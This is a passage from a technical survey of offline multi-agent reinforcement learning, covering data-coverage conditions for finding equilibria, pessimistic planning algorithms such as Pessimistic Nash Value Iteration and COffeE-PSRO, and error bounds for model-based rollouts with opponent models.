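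In game 1, b₁ is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and a₁ is player 1's best reply to it, so the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), with value 0.25. In game 2, a₂ is always better for player 1, and player 2's best reply is b₂, so the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), with value 0.75. Whichever game is the true one, the data cover its equilibrium and one of the two possible deviations from it.

Suppose the learner recommends a₁ with probability p and b₁ with probability q. We can bound the duality gap, the sum of the two players' possible gains, in each game:

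- In game 1, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.25p by playing b₁, and player 1 can get 0.5 − 0.25q by playing a₁. The duality gap is at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q).
- In game 2, player 1 can get 0.75 + 0.25q by playing a₂, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.75 − 0.25p by playing b₂. The duality gap is at least 0.25(p + q).

The two bounds add up to 0.5, so the duality gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. At least one player in that game can therefore gain 0.125 or more, so the equilibrium gap is at least 0.125. A learner can reach this lower bound in both games at once with p ≈ 0.19 and q ≈ 0.81. More data cannot help, because a million further records would still fit both games. If the players face the same choice at every step and γ = 0.99, the lower bounds are 25 for the duality gap and 12.5 for the equilibrium gap, out of 100.

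A learned model must assign a value to the empty cell. If it assigns 0 when the true value is 1, or the reverse, the planner chooses the equilibrium of the wrong game, and the duality gap is 0.75. If it assigns 0.5, the model's equilibrium is (a₂, b₁), the only joint action missing from the dataset.

### What is necessary and what is sufficient

Unilateral coverage is sufficient in zero-sum games. Cui and Du give an algorithm whose duality gap shrinks to zero as the data grow, at a rate that depends on C*. Unilateral coverage is also necessary, in the sense that no guarantee can hold for all games if the data may lack even one deviation. The data in the example above lack only one deviation, and the other records are plentiful. Cui and Du extend this example to any number of actions and to turn-based games.

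In some games, an equilibrium can still be found without unilateral coverage. Suppose the records contain only a₁ and show that it gives player 1 the maximum reward of 1 against both b₁ and b₂. Then (a₁, b₁) is an equilibrium whatever reward a₂ gives. Cui and Du note that a different condition, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, might also work.

At about the same time, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, reached a similar conclusion for linear games, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. In such games, a record of one joint action also carries information about others with similar features. Their counterexample is a pair of games with three actions per player. The data contain each game's equilibrium but no deviations from either, and the duality gap is at least 1 in one of the games. Payoffs in the pair run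 from −1 to 1, so a gap of 1 is 0.5 on the scale used here, twice the lower bound in Cui and Du's example.

Zhong and colleagues also show why unilateral coverage works. In a three-by-three payoff table, the equilibrium's row and column form a cross of five cells. Those five payoffs are enough to confirm that neither player can gain by deviating, whatever the other four are. Zhong and colleagues measure coverage by "relative uncertainty", which in this example is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records in the cell of the cross with the fewest. If four of the cells have 10,000 records each and the fifth has 24, the uncertainty is 0.2, the same as if all five had 24.

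They prove that their algorithm's error is at most proportional to the relative uncertainty, up to factors for the number of features and the horizon. They also prove that every algorithm has, on some game and dataset, an error of at least a fixed fraction of the relative uncertainty. Cui and Du regard their negative result as stronger, because it rules out relaxing the condition by even a single deviation.

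### How precisely to know each deviation

A rough estimate is enough for a deviation that is clearly bad. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, use this fact to weaken the coverage requirement. Their bound depends on how well the data cover the equilibrium and only one deviation for each agent, the one with the highest upper limit on its value. If the data cover that deviation poorly, a better-covered one can replace it, but the difference between their upper limits is then added to the bound.

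They illustrate this with a three-by-three game whose equilibrium payoff is 0.5. Each deviation leaves the player who makes it 0.25 worse off. Suppose the equilibrium makes up half of the records and each of the four deviations makes up 0.1%, and we want an error of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound based on C* requires 10 million records, while theirs requires 20,000. With 20,000 records, each deviation appears about 20 times, which is far too few to estimate its payoff to within 0.01 but roughly enough to see that it is worse than the equilibrium. If a deviation had no records, the upper limit on its payoff would stay high, so this refinement doesn't help with Cui and Du's pair of games.

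Zhang and colleagues also measure coverage differently when the learner uses a neural network or another restricted set of value functions. A candidate value function's Bellman error is the amount by which it violates the Bellman equation. They divide each candidate's average squared Bellman error on the deviation's visits by its average on the data, and take the largest ratio. This ratio is never larger than the corresponding ratio of visit frequencies, and it can be much smaller. For example, if every candidate treats two identical aisles the same way, records from one aisle also cover the other. With this measure, the guarantee assumes that the candidates include a nearly correct value function for every relevant joint policy, and that applying the Bellman equation to a candidate gives a function close to another candidate. If the aisles differ in a way that no candidate can represent,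 the measured coverage is misleading.

### Many players, and teams with one planner

For games with many players and any relation between their rewards, Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, prove that unilateral coverage is still sufficient. The data need not cover an exact equilibrium. If they cover a joint policy with an equilibrium gap of 0.05 and all unilateral deviations from it, the guarantee approaches a small multiple of 0.05. (The multiple arises because their measure adds up all the players' gains.)

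The required number of records grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, but it is also proportional to the concentrability coefficient, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, if ten agents have five actions each and the equilibrium is deterministic, unilateral coverage requires 41 of the 9.8 million joint actions in each state. In a one-step game, the coefficient would be 41 if the data were spread evenly over those 41 joint actions. If each agent in the logs instead independently chose its equilibrium action half the time and each of the other four an eighth of the time, a given deviation by one agent would appear on average once in 4,096 records, because the other nine agents must all choose their equilibrium actions. The coefficient would then be 4,096, and it would double with each additional agent.

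A cooperative game with one planner is effectively a single-agent problem, so the data need to cover only a good joint policy (single-policy coverage). Deviations don't need to be checked separately, because the agents share a reward and a deviation that helped one would help the whole team. A joint policy within ε of the best therefore has an equilibrium gap of at most ε.

Coverage depends on the agents' joint actions, and looking at each agent's actions separately can hide gaps. Suppose the two robots from the earlier route example take different routes in every record, and each robot takes each route in half of the records. No record then shows what happens when both take the short route, which is their best joint action.

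### Learning from expert demonstrations

Some datasets record experts playing an equilibrium but contain no rewards. The simplest way to learn from them is behaviour cloning, which copies how often each expert chose each action in each state. The learner doesn't have to compare the payoffs of actions, because the experts have already done so, but the data must show how the experts would play in every state an opponent could take the game to.

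*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that this requirement is unavoidable in two-player zero-sum games. In some games where a best response to one of the experts leads to states missing from the data, every method that relies only on the demonstrations leaves a constant duality gap, even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities. The problem doesn't arise with one agent, because a copy that behaves like the expert visits the same states.

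Covering the best responses to the experts is not enough. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-state game. From the first state, player 2 chooses whether to go to the second, where player 1 receives nothing, or to the third, where the players meet in a version of matching pennies that is worth 1 to player 1 under good play. Choosing the third state is a mistake against an expert, so the demonstrations never show it. A policy for player 1 copied from those demonstrations has therefore not learned how to play there, and player 2 can profit by entering that state.

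The demonstrations must therefore cover the states reachable by best responses to any policy, including bad policies. Without this coverage, the duality gap in a game of H steps can stay above (H−1)/120 on the scale used here, however many demonstrations there are. Unilateral coverage as Cui and Du define it already includes these states, because the deviating player may do anything.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) reports that even a perfect match with the experts' visits gives a useful guarantee only if those visits include every state. An expert who answers questions during training does help, because the learner can then enter the third state itself and ask what to do. Freihaut and colleagues show that the number of questions needed doesn't depend on any concentrability coefficient and grows like 1/ε², where ε is the target gap.

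### Private information and corrupted preferences

Bidders in an auction know their own valuations but not their rivals'. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step zero-sum games with this kind of private information. The dataset records both players' private information, as an auction platform's archive might, but each player must later act on its own information alone.

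In one family of games with K private types per player, C* is 4K when types are private and 4K² when both players see everything, or 40 and 400 with ten types. With different logs from the same games, C* can instead be larger when types are private. The difference comes entirely from the equilibria, which change with what the players know. For any fixed policy of one player, the coefficient for the other player's deviations is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the worst-covered situation and joint action, and a deviating player can always choose the relevant action there without knowing its rival's type. Policies trained on complete logs but deployed on robots with limited sensors would therefore need coverage around the equilibrium of the limited-information game.

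*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers data that contain no rewards, only labels showing which of two recorded runs each agent prefers. An attacker may alter a small fraction of the records. The bound on the gap this can cause is almost proportional to that fraction with uniform coverage, but proportional to its square root with unilateral coverage. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% cuts the bound to about a quarter with uniform coverage but only to a half with unilateral coverage. Collecting more data with the same share of corruption doesn't remove this part of the error.

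With preference data, the runs must cover the transitions, as before, and the differences between paired runs must cover the rewards. For example, if both runs in every pair contain the same number of collisions, the labels cannot reveal how much the agents mind colliding, even if the data contain thousands of collisions.

### Checking coverage when the equilibrium is unknown

C* depends on an equilibrium that the learner has not yet found. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". Uniform coverage avoids this problem because it can be checked by counting records, but it is infeasible when there are millions of joint actions.

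Chen and Zhang replace the unknown equilibrium with a known reference policy for each player, which lets us estimate the coefficient from data. They study one-step games in which each player pays a penalty for departing from its reference, equal to the KL divergence divided by a constant η. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty ensures that each action is at most e^η times as likely at equilibrium as under the reference. For a joint action of m players, the limit is e^(ηm), and this factor appears in their error bound.

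The result, however, is an equilibrium of the game with penalties, so a player may still gain by deviating in the original game. If each player has five actions and the reference chooses among them uniformly at random, this gain is at most ln 5/η, or about 1.6/η. To guarantee a gain below 0.05, η must be about 32, which makes e^(ηm) about 6 × 10²⁷ for two players. The check is therefore useful mainly when a policy close to the reference is acceptable.

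We can also check how well the data cover the candidate that the planner has produced. In a one-step game, this only requires counting the records of the candidate and its unilateral deviations. In a longer game, we also need to know where the deviations lead, which is hardest to estimate from the data where coverage is poor. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats full coverage of this kind as infeasible in large games. Among candidates that appear to have a small equilibrium gap, its method favors those for which the data give stronger evidence that the gap is small.

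Bounding the gap of a given candidate does not require knowing C*. The upper limit on the equilibrium gap from the start of this section uses only the data and the assumptions behind the limits, and Zhang and colleagues, like Cui and Du, choose joint policies by minimising a limit of this type. C* predicts how small the limit can become, and if coverage is poor, the limit stays large. For the candidate (a₁, b₁) in the pair of games above, it cannot fall below 0.75, because a₂ might give player 1 a payoff as high as 1 against b₁ instead of 0.25. A single reliable record of (a₂, b₁) would show which game is the true one.

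## Pessimistic planning with offline data

A planner that searches a learned model for the best policy tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates. Pessimistic planning counters this by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every state and joint action. If each penalty is at least as large as the most that the model's error there could change a policy's value, the policy's penalized value in the model is a lower bound on its true value.

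The bound follows from the exact formula for the value gap, in which V̂ − V is 1/(1−γ) times the average one-step error g(s, a) under the policy's occupancy in the model. Suppose that we know, for each state and joint action, a number u(s, a) at least as large as the size of g(s, a). If the local reward and transition errors are at most ε_R(s, a) and d(s, a), we can use

u(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + γ d(s, a)/(1−γ)

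Let V_low be the policy's value in the model after we subtract u from the reward. Then

V_low − V = (1/(1−γ)) × (average of g − u under ρ̂) ≤ 0

because g never exceeds u. If we also replace any negative value by 0 during planning, V_low is at most (2/(1−γ)) × (average of u under ρ) below V, where ρ is the policy's occupancy in the true environment. As in the argument for one agent in the previous section, the policy with the highest V_low can be worse than another policy π by at most this amount, computed for π. The comparison policy π can be the best one the data cover, or the one that produced the data.

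V_low depends heavily on the size of the penalty u. At the junction, the policy's value is 9.1 in the model and 8.2 in reality. A transition error of 0.1 gives u = 0.9 and V_low = 0.1. If we also know that finding the junction blocked lowers the value by at most 1, u falls to 0.09 and V_low is exactly 8.2.

### Lower limits for policies, upper limits for deviations

In a game, subtracting the penalty from every agent's reward can hide an incentive to deviate. In the earlier example, both robots always waited in the logs. No record shows one robot going alone, so the penalty reduces the value of doing so to 0. Waiting then looks like an equilibrium, although either robot would gain 0.75 by going alone.

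For deviations we have to add u instead of subtracting it. Going alone might then be worth as much as 1, while waiting is worth about 0.25, based on plentiful records. The difference, 0.75, is an upper bound on the equilibrium gap, and here it equals the true gap. The planner looks for a joint policy with a small difference between the upper limits on what agents could get by deviating and the lower limits on what they get by following the policy.

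Two-player zero-sum games allow a simpler procedure. Player 1 gets a lower bound on its value against every possible reply by subtracting u at every joint action. Player 2 wants the reward to be low, so it adds u everywhere. Each player then solves an ordinary zero-sum game.

### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

Cui and Du use this idea in Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, an algorithm for games of H steps with S states and with A and B actions for the two players. Its basic version processes n recorded runs as follows:

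1. Divide the runs at random into H equal parts, and use each part for one time step only. The estimates for a step are then independent of the values computed for later steps.
2. Count the records N of each state and joint action, and estimate the next-state probabilities from their frequencies. Where there are no records, set the reward to 0 and make all next states equally likely.
3. Set the penalty to b = 4H√(ι/N), where ι is a logarithmic factor that depends on the desired confidence. Where N is 0, use 1 instead.
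4. Start at the last step and work backwards. The lower value of a joint action is its reward plus the expected lower value of the next state, minus b. The upper value uses upper values and adds b. Replace lower values below 0 by 0, and upper values above the number of remaining steps by that number.
5. In each state, treat the lower values as the payoff table of a one-step zero-sum game and solve it. The result is the state's lower value. Do the same with the upper values.
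6. Give player 1 its policy from the lower tables and player 2 its policy from the upper tables.

We can apply the algorithm to the two games from the previous section that fit the same data. With plentiful records for the other entries, the missing payoff for (a₂, b₁) is 0 in the lower table and 1 in the upper table. The lower table is therefore game 1, where player 1 chooses a₁ and secures 0.25. The upper table is game 2, where player 2 chooses b₂ and concedes at most 0.75. The algorithm returns (a₁, b₂) with a guaranteed duality gap of at most 0.5, and the gap is exactly 0.5 in both games. Choosing the equilibrium of the wrong game would have given a gap of 0.75, while the best possible guarantee is a gap of 0.25.

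The proof of the general rate shows why the data must cover unilateral deviations. Player 1's loss is at most twice the expected total penalty when player 1 follows its true equilibrium policy and player 2 follows its policy from the lower tables. This pair is a unilateral deviation from the equilibrium, so any state and joint action it reaches with probability q at some step has at least about nq/(HC\*) records, where C\* is the unilateral concentrability coefficient. Weighting each penalty by q and summing over all combinations and steps gives a duality gap of order √(C\*SABH⁵/n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

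A refined version reduces this to √(C\*SABH³/n). It runs the basic algorithm on a third of the data to get rough reference values. It uses another third, which need not be divided by time step, to estimate the expected reference value of the next state. It divides the remaining third by time step and uses it only to estimate the small difference between the reference values and the final ones. It also bases its penalties on Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's.

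The better rate holds only when n is at least C\*SABH⁴. With 10 states, 10 actions per player, 10 steps and C\* = 50, that is 500 million runs. The refined bound is then about 0.3 out of 10, compared with 3.2 for the basic bound. Cui and Du note that the dependence on C\*, S and H cannot be improved, but they leave open whether the factor of AB is necessary.

### From the product of action counts to their sum

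*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that the factor AB is unnecessary. Its algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, handles discounted games without using reference values or splitting the data. It builds one model from counts of all N recorded transitions, starts every lower value at 0 and every upper value at 1/(1−γ), and updates both repeatedly. Each update solves a lower and an upper payoff table in every state, as before, and shrinks the remaining computational error by a factor of γ.

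The penalty is roughly √(c × variance/N(s, a, b)). Here N(s, a, b) is the number of records of joint action (a, b) in state s, c contains constants and a logarithm, and the variance is that of the next state's value in the learned model. A second term, proportional to 1/((1−γ)N(s, a, b)), dominates when there are too few records to estimate the variance reliably. For a joint action with no records, the penalty reaches about 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value.

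Yan and colleagues prove that each player loses at most ε compared with the value of the game once

N ≥ C\*S(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. (They use a slightly smaller version of C* that places less weight on frequently visited states and actions.) The result holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), so there is no minimum dataset like the one in the refined version of Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration. They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 10 actions per player, γ = 0.9 and C* = 50, a loss of 1 out of 10 takes about 10 million transitions.

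The sum A+B appears because an opponent's most damaging reply can always be a single action. In Cui and Du's proof, both policies in the comparison may randomise, so all AB joint actions in a state can contribute to the error. But when player 1 plays its equilibrium policy in the lower table, player 2's most damaging reply need not randomise, so only A joint actions matter in that state. The same argument for player 2 leaves B joint actions. With 100 actions per player, AB is 10,000 and A+B is 200.

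Two further steps make the proof work without splitting the data. The first replaces one state at a time with a state of fixed value, as in the earlier analysis of generative models. The second handles the variance in the penalty, which depends on the error x that the proof must bound. This gives an inequality of the form x ≤ p + q√x, which still bounds x because √x grows more slowly than x.

### Penalties for whole strategies

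With more than two players, a deviating agent faces several opponents who may all randomise, and the number of joint actions is again a problem. In their work on many-player games, Cui and Du therefore compute one penalty for a whole joint strategy instead of averaging the penalties of individual joint actions.

Suppose a joint strategy chooses uniformly among 100 joint actions, each with 100 records. The estimated payoff of each joint action has an error of about 0.1, up to constants, so averaging the individual penalties gives 0.1. But the estimates come from different records, and their errors partly cancel. The average of all 10,000 records has an error of only about 0.01. In one state, the two penalties are proportional to

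- Σ π(a)/√N(a) when we average the penalties of individual joint actions;
- √(Σ π(a)²/N(a)) when we penalise the strategy as a whole.

The second penalty must be valid for every strategy the planner might choose. Cui and Du cover the space of strategies with a fine grid and enlarge the penalty by the square root of the logarithm of the grid's size. This logarithm grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. If the designer supplies a short list of candidate strategies, the logarithm of the list's length replaces that sum.

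For general-sum games, their algorithm scores each joint policy by taking the upper limit on the value of an agent's best deviation, subtracting the lower limit on the agent's own value, and summing over all agents. It returns the joint policy with the smallest total. With m agents, the bound on the sum of all agents' gains is of order m√(H⁴S²(A₁ + … + A_m)C\*/n). It contains S² instead of S because the limits must hold for the value functions of all candidate policies at once. Finding the minimum may require checking every candidate, which is rarely feasible. In zero-sum games the minimisation is efficient, but the bound requires about H times as much data as the best possible rate.

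### Confidence sets for neural networks

Counting fails when almost no state appears in the data more than once. In their work on general function approximation, Zhang and colleagues start from a set of candidate value functions, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. For each joint policy, they keep the candidates that are consistent with the data. The smallest starting value among these is the lower bound on the policy's value, and the largest is the upper bound.

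A candidate f is consistent if f(s, a) is close to the average of its target, which is the reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state. The squared difference on individual records would be misleading, because the next state is random and the difference can be positive even for the true value function. The test therefore subtracts the smallest squared difference that any candidate achieves with the same targets. This correction works only if some candidate is close to the average target for f, which the coverage guarantee in the previous section also assumed.

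The planner then uses these limits to minimise the bound on the equilibrium gap. The same procedure works for Nash, coarse correlated and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action after seeing what the shared signal recommends. The guarantee covers only deviations within the chosen class of policies. It establishes how much data suffices, but does not provide a practical way to search all policies and value functions.

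### COffeE-PSRO

Nguyen and Wellman (2026) designed a practical method, COffeE-PSRO, in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which keeps a small set of policies and a table of their simulated payoffs. PSRO uses a solver to pick a mixture of these policies, trains a new policy against the mixture with reinforcement learning, and adds it to the table.

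PSRO normally needs a simulator of the game. COffeE-PSRO replaces it with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the recorded data, each of which predicts rewards, next states, observations and legal actions. The method then adds pessimism in three places:

- **A penalty on disagreement.** For each state and action, ρ is the largest difference between the reward predictions of any two networks, summed over the players. (This ρ is not an occupancy.) A new policy maximises the average predicted reward minus λρ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
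- **A term for the coverage of deviations.** In a fraction α of training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the new policy is trained only to keep ρ low. This favours policies against which the data reveal the results of many possible replies. The fraction α falls to zero during training.
- **A cautious solver.** Robust Replicator Dynamics (R2D) chooses the mixture using the ensemble's highest payoff estimates for deviations and its lowest for the current mixture.

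Nguyen and Wellman tested the method on a bargaining game. Two players divide a pool of items that each values differently, and neither knows the other's valuations. They take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the payoffs by 1%. If they reach no agreement within ten turns, both get nothing. The datasets contained 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games, played either at random or by a mixture of five equilibrium policies that ordinary PSRO had found.

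The comparison methods were Offline Equilibrium Finding (OEF), which uses the learned model without pessimism, and a variant (OEF-BC) that mixes OEF's solution with a policy imitating the data. The table gives the average regret over ten trials, in the game's payoff units, when the standard replicator-dynamics solver chooses the final mixture. The names in brackets are the solvers used during training.

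| Dataset | COffeE-PSRO (R2D) | COffeE-PSRO (standard) | OEF (standard) | OEF-BC (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 games, equilibrium play | 2.02 | 2.58 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| 500 games, random play | 4.23 | 4.20 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 games, equilibrium play | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 games, random play | 2.40 | 2.64 | 3.74 | 2.96 |
| 2,000 games, equilibrium play | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
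| 2,000 games, random play | 1.66 | 3.15 | 3.28 | 2.83 |

The full method had lower regret than OEF on all six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Much of the improvement came from the solver. On 2,000 random games, regret fell from 3.28 to only 3.15 with the two penalties alone, to 2.24 with the R2D solver alone, and to 1.66 with the penalties and solver combined.

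Imitation did worst on equilibrium data. In general-sum games, a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium, as the collisions at the junction showed. But with only 500 random games, imitation had the lowest average regret, perhaps because the ensemble had too little data to identify unreliable predictions.

More pessimism helped only up to a point. On 1,000 random games with α = 0.2, and with R2D also choosing the final mixture, regret was 2.26 for λ = 2, 2.12 for λ = 4 and 3.75 for λ = 6. Stronger penalties led to policies whose payoffs the model predicted more accurately, but they kept the search away from good strategies. Nguyen and Wellman chose λ and α by comparing regret on this dataset. They measured regret by training deviations in the real game, so someone with only recorded data could not tune the method this way. Because the deviations are trained, the measured regret is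 also only a lower bound.

Ensemble disagreement is only a heuristic for model error. The derivation at the start of this section requires the penalty to be at least as large as the model's one-step error everywhere, and nothing ensures that λρ is. The networks learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong prediction. In the logs where both robots always wait, every network might predict 0.2 for going alone when the true reward is 1. Because ρ compares only rewards, it also misses disagreement about the next state. In the bargaining game, disagreement rose with the model's payoff errors, which supports its use there. But the resulting limits on regret have no known probability of being correct, and R2D is not guaranteed to converge.

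### Worst-case models for connected vehicles

In *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid explicit penalties because they consider such uncertainty estimates subjective. Their method, MA-PMBRL, takes all models close to the one that best fits the data and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. If the true environment is among these models, a policy's worst-case value is again a lower bound on its true value.

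In the implementation, each car trains a neural network on its own records and those of cars within communication range. A gradient search then changes the network's parameters to lower the policy's estimated value, while keeping the network's predictions close to those it made before the search. The designer has to choose how far the predictions may move. The search may also miss the worst model, and then the value it returns can be higher than the true value.

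Wen and colleagues state a theorem that bounds the cars' total loss compared with an optimal policy. Part of the bound shrinks as the cars collect and share data, but a fixed part of at least 2√2 |A|R/(1−γ)³ per car remains, where |A| is the number of actions and rewards lie between −R and R. For two actions, R = 1 and the γ = 0.98 used in their tests, the fixed part is about 707,000, while the values of any two policies differ by at most 100. As stated, the theorem therefore gives no performance guarantee, however much data the cars collect.

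The theorem also assumes the cars face separate single-agent problems with the same dynamics. It does not show whether one car could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, or account for changes in each car's environment when the others learn.

In tests of MA-PMBRL, eight learning cars shared a simulated figure-eight road, including an intersection without signals, with four to twelve simulated human drivers. After 20 episodes of up to 150 seconds each, MA-PMBRL kept the cars moving better than most of the five other learning methods, but not as well as a hand-designed car-following rule. Increasing the communication range from 100 to 200 raised the communication load about fivefold and improved performance little. The cars collected new data throughout training, so these tests show that the method learns quickly but not how well it would do with a fixed dataset.

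### Learning without pessimism

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, show that pessimism is unnecessary in some games. They study one-step zero-sum games with the previous section's KL penalty, which keeps each player close to a known reference policy and gets weaker as η grows. Some methods for aligning language models use such games, with the original model as the reference and people's preferences between two responses as the payoff.

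Their algorithm fits a payoff function to the data by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. With n records, its duality gap is at most of order (η + η³)C/n, where C measures unilateral coverage. Earlier pessimistic methods had bounds of order 1/√n for the same games.

The KL penalty makes this possible because it prevents small payoff errors from causing large changes in behaviour. A player's best response gives each action a probability proportional to

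(reference probability) × exp(η × expected payoff)

Suppose two actions have payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, and the estimates swap these values. Without the penalty, the player switches completely from the better action to the worse one. With η = 1 and a reference that assigns both actions equal probability, the probability of the better action falls only from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

Such a shift also causes little loss, because near the best response the loss grows with the square of the change in probabilities. A payoff error of size E changes the equilibrium probabilities by at most 2ηE, so the loss is proportional to E² when η is fixed. The squared error of a least-squares fit falls like 1/n, so the loss does too.

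The players could still move to joint actions that the data cover poorly. The zero-sum structure limits this danger, because an error that makes a joint action look better for one player makes it look equally worse for the other. In the proof, the errors cancel at joint actions where both players deviate from the equilibrium, which leaves only the errors at unilateral deviations.

Coverage remains essential, and the penalty makes the requirement stricter in one respect, because each player's equilibrium policy now gives some probability to every action that the reference allows. If the payoffs form a table with unrelated entries, unilateral coverage therefore requires records of every allowed joint action, and a dataset like the one that lacked (a₂, b₁) does not qualify. This assumption excludes the completely unknown outcomes that pessimism guards against.

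The duality gap here also includes the KL penalties, so with K actions per player and a uniform reference, the gap in the original game can be larger by up to 2 ln K/η. A larger η reduces this difference but increases the η³ term. Even if C stays the same, choosing η to balance the two gives a bound for the original game that falls only as 1/n^(1/4), slower than the pessimistic rate of 1/√n. The result is most useful when staying close to the reference is part of the goal.

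Chen and Zhang extend the approach to general-sum games. They obtain a rate of 1/n for Nash equilibria and 1/√n for coarse correlated equilibria, and conclude that the faster rate depends on the players randomising independently, not on the zero-sum structure. They leave Markov games, where transition errors accumulate over time, to future work.

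## Learned models of the other agents and short rollouts

The planners in the previous sections choose a policy for every agent, so their models only have to predict how the environment responds to a joint action. A company that controls one robot on a shared floor also has to predict what the other robots will do. It can split its simulator into a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and joint action, and a separate model for each of the other robots, which predicts that robot's action from the state. Papers call the models of other agents *opponent models*, even when the agents cooperate. If one robot gets new software and the floor stays the same, the company only has to retrain that robot's model.

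### How the errors add up

Let d again be the error of the dynamics model, and let the opponent-model error for each other agent be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between its true and modelled action probabilities. Any of these predictions can be wrong in a simulated step, so the step's total error is at most d + e, where e is the sum of the opponent-model errors. With d = 0.01 and two other agents modelled to within 0.02 each, the total is at most 0.05.

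The simulation lemma then limits the value gap for a full simulated run to

|V − V̂| ≤ γ(d + e)/(1−γ)² + e/(1−γ)

The last term appears because the reward at each step depends on the other agents' current actions as well as the state. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 19.8 out of a possible 20, so it guarantees almost nothing even though the models are fairly accurate. The bound assumes that every mispredicted action matters, but a wrong prediction about a robot at the far end of the warehouse may change neither the reward nor anything else nearby.

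### Starting from recorded states

One response is to simulate only a few steps at a time. In a branched rollout, the learner picks a state from its real data, simulates k steps from there with the new policy and the learned model, and trains on the simulated steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) analyses this method for a single agent. Longer rollouts accumulate more model errors, while shorter ones depend more on the recorded starting states, which come from an older policy and may differ from those the new policy would reach.

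Let c be the policy shift, the largest total variation distance in any state between the action distributions of the old and new policies. Janner and colleagues first assumed that a model with error d on the old data could have an error of d + 2c under the new policy. Each extra simulated step then adds (d + 2c)/(1−γ) to the bound and removes at most c/(1−γ), so the bound is smallest at rollout length zero, where the model is not used.

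They then measured how fast the error really grows. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept changing the policy and recorded the model's error under each new version. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly for models with more training data. If d stands for the error under the new policy, their bound becomes

V ≥ V_branch − [ kd/(1−γ) + γᵏc/(1−γ)² ]

where V_branch is the value under branched rollouts. (The original is twice as large because it allows negative rewards.) An extra step now adds d/(1−γ) and removes γᵏc/(1−γ), so simulation helps if d is smaller than c.

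### The bound with several agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, extended this analysis to several agents and built a training method on it, AORPO. In the convention used here, their bound is

|V − V_branch| ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × [ kd + (k+1)e + γᵏ⁺¹c(1 + 1/(1−γ)) ]

- The term kd is the dynamics error over k simulated steps.
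- The term (k+1)e is the opponent-model error. It has one more step than the dynamics error because the last reward depends on one more set of predicted actions.
- The last term is the policy shift. Here c is the sum of the shifts of all agents, including the learner, because all their old policies helped to produce the recorded starting states. This term shrinks as the rollout gets longer.

With the same errors as before and a policy shift of 0.05 for each of the three agents, d = 0.01, e = 0.04 and c = 0.15. The bound is smallest at k = 22, where it is 42. This is above the possible maximum of 20, so the bound doesn't constrain the policy's value. (The printed formula gives 4.2, but it uses normalised values, which can be at most 1, and it allows negative rewards.)

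If every error and shift is ten times smaller, the bound falls to 4.2 out of 20. The best rollout length is still 22, because it depends only on the ratios between the errors and shifts.

| Rollout length k | Dynamics error | Opponent-model error | Policy shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 5.99 | 6.07 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 4.63 | 5.21 |
| 22 | 0.44 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 4.22 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.08 | 0.46 | 5.54 |
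| 100 | 2.00 | 8.08 | 0.04 | 10.12 |

A loose step in the proof makes medium-length rollouts look best in the table. After three simulated steps, the model can have made only three steps' worth of errors, but the proof counts k steps' worth. For these smaller errors, the ordinary simulation lemma for a full run gives a bound of 1.98, less than half the best value in the table. Whenever the branched bound favours any simulation, the simulation lemma gives a smaller bound for simulating the full run.

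A more careful count adds up the error from each step before a reward. A step in the real environment under the old policies adds c, and a step in the model under the new policies adds d + e. This gives a simpler rule, that the rollout should continue as long as the next simulated step adds less than c. So if the model's error is the same at every step, the best length is either zero or unlimited. Short rollouts make sense when the error grows during the rollout, as it tends to when the simulation drifts away from the recorded states.

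### One poor opponent model

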